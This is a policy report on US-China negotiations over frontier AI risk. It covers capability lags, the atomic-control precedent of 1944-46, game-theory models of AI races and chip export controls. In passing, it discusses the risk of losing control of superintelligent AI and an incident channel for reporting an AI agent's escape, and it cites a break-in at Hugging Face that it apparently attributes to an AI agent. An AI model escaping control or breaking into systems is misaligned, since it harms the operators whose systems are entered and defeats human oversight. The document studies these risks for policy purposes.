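| Four months, Epoch's average for early 2026 | 15 September 2026 | Preparations for the Washington meeting |
| Six to seven months, Epoch's estimate for cyber skills | 15 November to 15 December 2026 | The Washington agreement and, at about the same time, the Shenzhen meeting and the G20 summit |
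| One year | 15 May 2027 | Washington, Shenzhen and probably Miami, with five months to spare |

The example assumes that a general score is a fair guide to dangerous abilities, that the average holds in the individual case, and that some company publishes the weights. It also counts from the Beijing summit, although the strongest public model in Epoch's data at that time, GPT-5.5 Pro, had already been available for three weeks, since 23 April. The 132 days are a single observation, and the presidents' calendars probably had more to do with that interval than the difficulty of the subject.

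Real events moved faster than the example. Moonshot announced K3, an open-weight model, two months after the Beijing summit. If Artificial Analysis ranked it correctly, K3 overtook the standard version of GPT-5.5 within twelve weeks of GPT-5.5's release.

With a lag of one year, the governments would have nearly three times the interval between the Beijing and Washington meetings. That might be enough to get the incident channel running and exchange testing methods, but hardly enough to negotiate a treaty. With a lag of four months, they couldn't respond to models one at a time, so an agreement would have to specify in advance what happens when any new model shows a certain ability. Domestic rules on testing before release would also have to be written before the models appear, so the short lag supports acting early in general and only partly supports holding a summit.

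### Are these the right two parties?

The United States is far ahead of China in AI compute. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't obtain foreign memory chips. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. One could conclude that Washington should regulate its own companies without involving Beijing.

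Danger isn't proportional to compute. Chinese companies have about a seventh as much compute as American ones, but their models trail American models by only months, and a model that can attack a bank is dangerous even if a better one exists elsewhere. National totals also exaggerate the difference in what each country can train because, as Epoch AI points out, the leading companies don't use most of the world's AI compute. The American lead is far from the atomic monopoly of the late 1940s. The gap in compute matters more for the terms of a deal, since a limit that froze compute at today's shares would suit Washington better than Beijing.

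Another objection is that the presidents don't own the models. Companies produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, and Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. A president can promise only what he can make such companies do. Trump's executive order of June 2026 only invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before a release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

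But the government can do more when it wants to. In the summer of 2026 it delayed the release of Claude Fable 5, which led several of America's partners to seek reassurance about their access to American models, according to Tanner and colleagues. Regulation should also be easier because compute is concentrated in a few firms. The objection is therefore better evidence that the two presidents need domestic rules to back their promises than that they are the wrong people to make them. The objection is stronger for open-weight models, because regulating the company doesn't affect copies already in circulation.

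Both the United States and China depend on other countries for parts of the AI chip supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, although a plant in the United States began operating in 2025. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make most of the fast memory that the chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment and many of the materials. A disruption at any of these points could slow AI development in both countries, but Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to supply shocks as the United States.

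How much this matters depends on what the presidents want to agree on. They can open an incident line or promise human control of weapons without consulting Taiwan or the Netherlands. But if they want to limit the growth of compute, the suppliers would have to help enforce the limit, as they already do with export controls. The suppliers aren't neutral. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the chip supply chain, in June 2026, and Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement. Taiwan could hardly join the talks as a government in its own right, since Beijing claims it as Chinese territory.

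### The countries left out

Cai Cuihong's objection to a closed club of technological powers has considerable support outside Washington and Beijing. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where all 193 member states could take part. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI. Most other groups put safety first. A US-China deal on risks would address safety but might well ignore capacity-building.

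Both powers are also recruiting other countries. Twenty-nine countries have signed China's agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, though none is Western and few are African. The US-led Pax Silica has 24 signatories. Several participants at a July meeting of officials and experts, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, feared that the two initiatives would deepen the "bipolar framing" of AI governance. Talks between Trump and Xi might soften the rivalry, but they would also reinforce the assumption that the role of other countries is to choose a side.

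Defenders of a bilateral deal reply that a wider one can follow, as Kissinger and Allison planned. The UN's weakness gives this argument some support. The UN Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and the United States sent only working-level officials to Geneva. Participants at the July meeting doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantive unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on specific matters, such as how to respond to incidents with open-weight models.

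The reply is convincing when the two powers promise to restrain only themselves. If they agree to keep humans in control of their weapons, no third country loses anything. The reply is much weaker for open-weight models, because restricting them would fall heavily on countries that can't build their own. Some participants in July thought China had done more for such countries by releasing open models than through its diplomacy, and several companies are turning to those models where American ones are less accessible or affordable. Slowing these releases would give the two governments more time than almost any other measure, but it would also deprive the excluded countries of the part of frontier AI they can use.

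## What happened when leaders tried to control the atomic bomb early?

The closest precedent for reaching an agreement before a dangerous technology spreads is the attempt to control the atomic bomb between 1944 and 1946. The United States was the only country with the bomb from July 1945 until August 1949. Several people close to Roosevelt and Truman wanted to use this lead to reach an understanding with the Soviet Union, and in June 1946 the United States presented an official plan at the United Nations. The Soviet Union rejected it and kept building its own bomb.

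### Bohr's appeals to Roosevelt and Churchill

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the question of controlling the atomic bomb before one had been built. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, joined the Anglo-American bomb project and soon expected an arms race with the Soviet Union. He wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet government about the bomb before they used it, while the three countries were still allies. The *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950) quotes his wartime memoranda, in which he argued that safety would require international control of every major technical enterprise, industrial as well as military.

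Bohr put his case to Churchill and Roosevelt in person. *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (Aaserud, 2006) describes Bohr's meeting with Churchill on 16 May 1944 as a disaster. Churchill was preparing for D-Day and spent much of the time talking to his science adviser. Roosevelt received Bohr warmly on 26 August. But in a brief note of 19 September, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), the two leaders rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" and ordered enquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. They distrusted Bohr mainly because a Soviet physicist had invited him to Moscow, although he had drafted his refusal with the British Secret Service.

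Bohr wanted Roosevelt or an envoy to speak privately to Stalin, according to an account in The New York Review of Books by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory. Bohr had not suggested informing the world. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), which Vannevar Bush, the American government's chief science administrator, wrote three days after the rejection, shows how garbled the idea had become. Bush believed that Bohr wanted to disclose the bomb at once, threaten Germany with it and keep it under Anglo-American control after the war.

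A clearer explanation might still have failed. Churchill still opposed telling Stalin anything in July 1945, when the three allies met at Potsdam just after the first successful bomb test. Truman, who had replaced Roosevelt in April, mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin, but he left his interpreter behind to keep the remark casual. According to Truman, Stalin wished him luck with it. The secrecy protected less than the Americans and British supposed, because Soviet spies had already infiltrated the project.

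### Stimson's direct approach

In July 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson still argued that Washington should consider requiring political reform in the Soviet Union before sharing the atomic discovery. By 11 September, when he wrote his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he had concluded that Moscow would resent such a demand and that it would make agreement less likely.

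Stimson estimated that the Soviet Union would need between four and twenty years to learn how to make the bomb. He cared less about the exact date than about whether the Soviets would be willing partners by then. He warned that if the Americans negotiated with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet distrust would grow and Moscow would work harder to catch up.

Stimson proposed that the United States consult Britain and then make Moscow a direct offer. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three promised never to use one without the others' consent, and they might share the civilian benefits of atomic energy. Stimson opposed starting in an international body because he thought Moscow would not take a debate among many small nations seriously. France, China and the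 UN could join later. Kissinger and Allison later recommended much the same order for AI, with the leading powers first and everyone else afterwards.

Stimson admitted that he was gambling on Soviet good faith and that the approach might help Moscow get the bomb a little sooner. He proposed no inspections, so it is unclear how Washington would have known whether Soviet work had stopped.

The cabinet discussed Stimson's proposal on 21 September, his last day in office. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, cabinet members mostly debated whether to share information about the bomb, though the core of his plan was the direct approach. Navy Secretary James Forrestal called the bomb "the property of the American people". In polls that month, about 70% of the public and over 90% of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets. Robert Patterson,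 who took over Stimson's duties, supported Stimson in the *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. Truman had told Stimson that he agreed with the approach, but never fully committed to it.

Secretary of State James Byrnes raised the control of atomic energy directly with the Soviets in Moscow in December 1945, but he asked for less than Stimson had wanted. Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission to study the issue, the kind of international forum that Stimson had advised against.

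### The American plans and the Soviet reply

Byrnes then set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which asked a board of consultants for a detailed plan. David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company, chaired the board, and Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. The board wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares it with the proposals that followed.

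The report argued that inspection alone would not work. The same uranium can feed a power station or a bomb, so inspectors at a nationally owned plant would have to judge its owners' intentions. The board wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the mines, the refineries and every plant with a military use. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed. The plan also relied on supplying countries with "denatured" fuel that they could not turn into bombs. Experts at the time believed such fuel could be made, but it is impossible.

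Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch made the proposal tougher and more favourable to private business. It called for international controls before the United States gave up its bombs. Five days after Baruch presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with atomic weapons banned first and controls set up later.

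| Subject | Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko's proposal, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | The United States hands over information, plants and bombs in stages, with the bombs last | A survey of Soviet resources comes first, and American bombs go last | States ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect |
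| Control and inspection | The Authority owns mines and dangerous plants and inspects civilian ones | The Authority owns only dangerous plants and inspects or licenses the rest, while private companies can mine and refine | No international ownership, but a committee under the Security Council oversees compliance |
| Sanctions | None specified | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |
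| Veto | Not mentioned | No veto on atomic matters | The veto applies to all atomic matters |

The United States and the Soviet Union found it hardest to agree on the order of steps. The Carnegie Endowment explains that Baruch promised the United States would eliminate its stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. Until then, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and its progress to a country that was still making bombs. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace objected that these were Moscow's only two sources of bargaining power, and that Washington wanted both revealed before it decided whether to continue.

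The survey was also a military risk for the Soviet Union. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet programme before it produced a bomb, and American planners had great difficulty choosing targets because they knew so little about the programme.

Gromyko's sequence put the risk on the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs within months while the Soviet Union kept the larger army in Europe and punished its own violators. Washington could not accept this, and historians think Moscow did not expect it to.

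The veto got more public attention than it deserved. Baruch wanted to stop any permanent member of the Security Council from using the veto to block its own punishment. But Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote. The Soviet Union had good reason to want the veto, since the United States and its allies dominated the UN. Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he could hardly compromise on it.

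The two sides moved closer to agreement on inspections. In the autumn of 1946, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned his superiors that they appeared to oppose all verification. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov then proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved the proposal on 9 November. But these bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, and the two sides still disagreed about the veto and the order of disarmament.

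### The vote and the Soviet bomb

At the end of December, the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to OSTI's *international control*, the Soviet government justified its abstention by saying that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Debate continued into 1948, but the plan had effectively failed by early 1947.

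Both countries had kept working on bombs throughout the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, just under four years after Stimson wrote his memorandum, at the very bottom of his range. The test surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had usually predicted twenty years. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and few officials knew enough about it to question him. Zaidi and Dafoe blame this secrecy for much of the American overconfidence. The overconfidence also made an agreement seem less urgent, since many officials believed the United States could stay ahead for decades.

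### Would Stalin have accepted any terms?

In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), the historian David Holloway examines cables between Stalin and Molotov from the last months of 1946. The cables show that both men followed the talks closely, but Holloway warns that this doesn't mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945 and wanted to deny Washington any political gain from its monopoly. He could pursue both aims by criticising the Baruch Plan while offering a reasonable-sounding alternative. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

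The crash programme is the strongest part of this evidence, because Stalin began it before Stimson wrote his memorandum. Gromyko's recollection is weaker because it came decades later. He also said Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either, so even by his account the refusal depended partly on American policy. The cables from late 1946 cannot show how Stalin would have answered a private approach in 1944.

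Bohr had hoped that such an approach might change the whole character of Soviet policy, and Oppenheimer regretted that nobody made it. Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking in 1945 and 1946 would probably not have prevented the failure, which they call "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been sufficient. They identify few circumstances that might have changed the result, but cite one historian's speculation that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945.

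Accounts also differ on whether the American offer was sincere. *The Baruch Plan*, a study published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls the plan an early and serious attempt at control. Zaidi and Dafoe cite historians who think Baruch was at best weakly committed, and one who regards the plan as deliberate propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope and was negotiating for show.

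Stalin would almost certainly have refused any deal that left the United States with bombs and the Soviet Union without them. It is harder to say whether he would have accepted an equal freeze, because Washington never offered one. The episode is therefore better evidence against the Baruch Plan than against a direct approach between leaders.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study with AI in mind. One of their more hopeful lessons is that a frightening new technology can turn proposals that would normally seem naive into official policy. The American government did formally offer to give up its most powerful weapon, but much of the support for the offer came from officials who wanted a popular policy or expected Moscow to take the blame for refusing. That support disappeared once the talks became difficult.

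The leading country's reluctance to give up its advantage applies most directly to AI. In 1946 many American officials thought they could win an arms race, so they saw little reason to make concessions to avoid one. Trump's refusal to slow AI development rests on similar confidence. The trailing country's refusal to accept a lasting disadvantage also applies, since a cap on compute at present levels would lock in China's. Inspections would again expose secrets to a rival, which Zaidi and Dafoe regard as one of the basic obstacles to arms control.

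In 1946 the US government owned every atomic bomb and could have ordered production to stop, whereas private companies in two countries now build frontier AI. This makes restraint harder to impose, but it may make an agreement easier to reach. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal nuclear and conventional strength would have helped Washington and Moscow agree on symmetrical terms. China's best models trail the American ones by months, so a freeze would put it at less of a disadvantage than a nuclear freeze would have put a country with no bomb. If so, the best time to negotiate may be when the country that is behind has nearly caught up.

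Additional nuclear weapons are also worth much less to a country once it can reliably retaliate after an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point at which more capable AI stops being useful, so the country leading in AI may never feel that it has enough.

The negotiators of 1946 had something physical to control. Uranium came from mines and passed through large plants that an authority could own. Even so, Groves badly underestimated the Soviet Union's ability to obtain it. AI chips are also physical and can be counted to some extent, but the models trained on them are files, which can be copied without removing the original.

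## Would both countries gain from an agreement?

The United States and China may both fear that AI will escape human control and still race to build it, because each would be worse off if it held back alone. Whether they would gain from an agreement depends on small differences in how each government ranks four outcomes: both hold back, both race, it races alone, or it holds back alone.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

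Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose each state must either restrain itself or race, without knowing what the other will do. Restraint might mean testing every model thoroughly before release, or not building a certain kind of system. The numbers in the table are invented, and a higher number means a better result for the state that is choosing. The same numbers apply to the other state when it chooses.

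| This state's choice | The other restrains itself | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Racing | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the other state restrains itself. Restraint is worth 4p on average, since it yields nothing if the other state races. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing if 4p is at least 2 + p, which means p must be at least two-thirds. A government that thinks its rival is only 50% likely to hold back will therefore race, even though it would prefer that neither did.

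If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is worth 2 + 3p. Restraint would do as well only if p were at least 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever it believes about the other, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4 each.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the game with the 3 a trust dilemma. Others call it a stag hunt or an assurance game. The game with the 5 is the prisoner's dilemma. According to *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), players in a stag hunt refuse to cooperate out of fear, while players in a prisoner's dilemma refuse out of both fear and greed.

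Talks can help in a trust dilemma if they make each side more confident that the other will hold back, but a bare promise is weak evidence. A state that secretly means to race gets 3 if it persuades its rival to hold back and 2 if it doesn't, so it too has a reason to promise restraint. Talks are more useful if they produce evidence that such a state would not want to give. They can also lower the confidence each side needs before holding back. If each could discover that the other was racing in time to catch up, the payoff for holding back alone might rise from 0 to 1, and the confidence needed would fall from two-thirds to one half.

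Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires different payoffs. A guaranteed penalty of 2 for racing alone would cut that payoff from 5 to 3 and restore the trust dilemma. If the other side detected only half of all cheating, the penalty would have to be 4 to have the same effect. Repetition can also remove the incentive to cheat. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first round, but loses 2 in every later round if its rival responds by racing from then on. Cheating then brings no net gain on average as long as each round has at least a one-in-three chance of leading to another. This offers some reassurance on recurring matters, such as warnings about incidents, but none if the first state to build a powerful enough system wins for good.

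Both states must also be in a trust dilemma for confidence to matter. If Washington's payoff for racing alone is 5 and Beijing's is 3, Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing knows this, so it races too.

### How much fear would it take?

Katzke and Futerman address Americans who want the United States to build superintelligence first because it would bring a decisive military advantage. Researchers use the term for an AI that far surpasses humans. Katzke and Futerman reply that if it would bring such an advantage, a rival would have reason to attack American data centres before the work was finished. Losing control of the system would endanger the state that built it. Even a controlled system would give the few people who ran it enough power to overturn democracy at home. A state that understood these dangers should prefer that nobody built such a system.

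In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. A one-in-nine chance that the other side holds back would then be enough to justify restraint. They add that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. Mutual restraint would still be stable in that case, but it would require much more trust. If racing alone were worth 3.9 in the table above, each government would have to be 95% sure that the other would hold back.

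They also describe a case in which racing is rational. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will race despite knowing the danger, because racing is the smaller risk.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to calculate how much fear would change this. In their model, a state that races moves faster than one that pauses, but has a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. Pausing is safe. The result depends mainly on the ratio of the harm from a catastrophe to the benefit of winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give three ranges. Below a ratio of about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9,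 they are in a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30% of what the winner gets, the lower threshold drops to about 0.8.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply that evenly matched states need the least fear of catastrophe to keep a mutual pause stable, although they describe racing as dominant when the two states are close. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning when both pause, the state behind will join the pause only if it puts the cost of catastrophe above 3.1. By racing alone, it could raise its chance of winning from 20% to 53%, about the same improvement an evenly matched state would get, while running a smaller risk of causing the catastrophe itself. In this model, the state behind is therefore harder to persuade than the leader, but it becomes easier to persuade as it catches up.

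These figures show how the answer depends on fear, but they don't measure how afraid Trump and Xi are. The 15% is an estimate based on surveys of experts, and the model allows each state only one decision. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### Knowing too much about a rival

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that one kind of knowledge about the other side can make a race more dangerous, although more knowledge has seemed helpful so far.

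In this model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; if it doesn't, there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

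Each team settles on a level of safety that it would not benefit from changing on its own. The table shows the probability of disaster with two teams, calculated using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
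| Enmity 0.5, maximum 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When everyone's capability is known, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead runs an 80% risk of disaster, while one that is a full point ahead runs none. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't cut precautions when the race is close, and they are the safest in every row of the table.

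This counts against a careless exchange of information between Washington and Beijing. If American officials learned that an unreleased Chinese model had nearly caught up, they would have a reason to shorten testing of their own model. But in the last row, where enmity is moderate and speed depends mostly on taking risks, it is safer for every team to know everything than to know only its own position, so the result is not a general argument for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues' model also leaves out information about intentions and includes no way for the teams to make an agreement. They acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

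Each side already knows roughly how capable the other's models are, because companies publish test results and outsiders check them. The extra danger comes from sharing what isn't public, such as the abilities of unreleased models. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing models, which should be fairly safe as long as each keeps its results to itself.

The risk also depends on the number of competitors. In the model, with an enmity of 1, a maximum capability of 2 and no information, the risk is zero with two teams and 60% with five. Since the real competitors are companies, an agreement between two governments would leave much of this danger in place if each let its own companies keep racing one another.

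### What the two governments say they want

Chinese leaders often talk as if they were in a trust dilemma. Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI was advancing at "staggering speed" and called for measures to "forestall loss of control". At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned of "reckless competition among countries". In September 2026, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards wrote that AI had shown signs of improving itself, perhaps faster than humans could foresee or control. These statements come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the American advocacy group MIRI, which looked for encouraging ones.

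China does not offer to slow down its AI development in any of the official statements that MIRI collected. In most of them, it asks for global rules, often under the United Nations, rather than a deal with Washington. Beijing also insists on its right to develop. When the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against American chip rules in November, it named China's "development interests" alongside its sovereignty and security, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. A country that is behind has an interest in calling for caution, so these statements are equally consistent with a sincere fear of losing control and a wish to restrain the country that is ahead.

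Trump's best-known remark on the AI race is that whoever wins it will probably "win, period". This describes a prisoner's dilemma, because it implies that a country does best by racing while the other holds back. His later support for "moderate regulations" suggests that he sees some value in joint restraint, but he has not said what he would give up for it.

Before and during the Beijing summit, Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) collects his remarks. He wanted the talks to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, not to restrain the two states themselves. These positions are consistent if the two governments are competing over the pace of development but share the problem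 of terrorism.

Katzke and Futerman point out that a country can try to stay ahead in technology generally without racing to build a superintelligence. Trump could therefore keep trying to stay ahead of China and still accept a limit on the most dangerous systems, although he has not proposed one.

### Chip controls and copied models

The two governments' actions on chips are better evidence than their speeches, because those actions require them to give something up. In January 2026 Washington relaxed its controls by reviewing applications to export certain advanced chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). One of the conditions in the Federal Register was that sellers could ship no more than half as many units of a product to China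 and Macau as they shipped for use in the United States.

By the Beijing summit in May, Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, according to a Reuters report that Fudan University cites. That would allow sales of up to about 750,000 chips in total. Nvidia had delivered none by late May. Trump said the Chinese had chosen not to buy because "they want to develop their own", while Fudan's researchers blamed the American conditions.

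In November, by contrast, Washington tightened its chip controls. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips had been renting time on them in foreign data centres, especially in South-East Asia, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. A rule released on 16 November aims to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power. That is about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

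Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting work between linked data centres, and chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also requires licences to export certain chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It covers remote computing used to train models for Chinese customers, and companies that already rent out more than the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)).

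The rule's effect could be large. Before it, China was expected to rent nearly a third of its advanced compute abroad by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). How much of this compute China loses will depend on enforcement.

Washington released the rule three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, which was awkward timing for the talks on AI risks. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the Commerce Department to issue it, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign of a split within the government. Bessent, the leading American in the AI talks, pushed the rule through, according to a Politico report cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. But Rush Doshi, who worked on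 China in Biden's National Security Council, attributes the rule to the controversy over Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of the controls, who had just resigned as head of Nvidia. If Doshi is right, the rule is weaker evidence of Washington's attitude to the AI talks than its timing suggests.

Chip controls make it harder for China to race, which may be worth more to Washington than a promise it can't check. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that falls further behind must fear catastrophe more before it will agree to pause, so the controls may also make China less willing to stop. Despite the controls, China is still willing to talk. Xi met Trump as planned and called for closer coordination on AI safety.

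Washington also accuses Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Before the Beijing summit, a White House memorandum alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to do this, mostly by actors based in China. If this is true, American companies have reason to guard their models more closely. It also suggests that racing alone is worth less than Trump assumes, because a lead that others can copy within months is unlikely to decide everything.

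### The American case against talking

American critics fear that talks would give China time to catch up. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can, which complicates cooperation. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites an estimate that a shortage of compute will hold China back for another 24 to 36 months. During the Beijing summit, Anthropic released an essay, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. According to Fudan University, the essay warned that Chinese laboratories could come within a few months of American models through gaps in the export controls, computing abroad and distillation, and it called for measures to slow them down. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it would gain from such measures.

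Time passes whether or not the two governments talk, so talks help China catch up only if they lead Washington to forgo something it would otherwise have done. Neither the SI Dialogue nor the incident channel requires it to slow development or postpone controls. The objection is much stronger against a pause, because the country that is ahead would lose more from one. McGuire himself thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence, according to VOA.

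Another fear is that Beijing will use the talks to win relief from chip controls. Harding wants Trump to reject any agreement that weakens controls on advanced chips or the machines that make them. He also doubts that guardrails would meaningfully constrain China if nobody could verify or enforce them. There is some support for his concern in The Business Times, which describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. But this bargain was part of the trade truce, not the AI talks, and Washington broke with it in November while the AI talks were under way. The relaxation in January also came months before the two governments agreed to resume those talks.

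Washington could still reasonably relax chip controls in exchange for something valuable, such as China's acceptance of a burdensome limit that Washington could check. Allowing China more chips would be one way to change the payoffs, as a prisoner's dilemma requires. Harding's objection is convincing if China offers only a general statement about safety in return.

Critics also worry that sharing information could expose secrets. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026) reports that Washington told its delegation to Beijing in May to throw away everything it had received or acquired there, probably for fear of spying. A report on how an AI agent escaped could reveal what the agent can do, or a weakness in the systems it attacked. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that the incident channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive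 information. Still, a useful warning can be short. To prevent retaliation, it would need to tell Beijing that the attack was an accident, which networks were affected and whether it was over, but it could leave out the model's weights and training methods. OpenAI has already published more detail than that about the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Chinese suspicions of Washington

Beijing has its own reason to think that safety talks are meant to preserve an American lead, since Bessent has said he wants to keep one. In an interview reported by Reuters, he also said that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". Fudan's researchers take this as an ambition to write the world's rules. The suspicion is better founded about Washington's aims than about the talks, because no known American proposal in the talks would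 cap Chinese AI. Washington instead holds China back with export controls, which it imposes without Beijing's agreement.

Chinese officials distrust American offers as well as restrictions. Under the terms of January 2026, the H200 chips had to pass through the United States for testing, and Washington took a share of the revenue. Fudan's researchers report that these terms increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access, or "backdoors". They also think that accepting the terms could amount to recognising American authority over China's supply chain. Even if the testing involves no tampering, China has good reason to avoid depending on American chips, because Washington has shown that it can change the terms within a year.

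The November rule added to doubts about American good faith. China's Foreign Ministry called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said that it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed. The published results of the Washington summit contain no promise to leave chip controls alone, so this complaint must rest on the tacit bargain or on something unpublished. American officials complained in turn that Chinese rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly and in smaller amounts than expected. The rule's treatment of chip rentals may trouble Beijing further. According to National Law Review, American officials maintain that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, although the department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity. Reinterpreting its own rules in this way may make it harder for Washington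 to convince others that it will interpret an agreement consistently.

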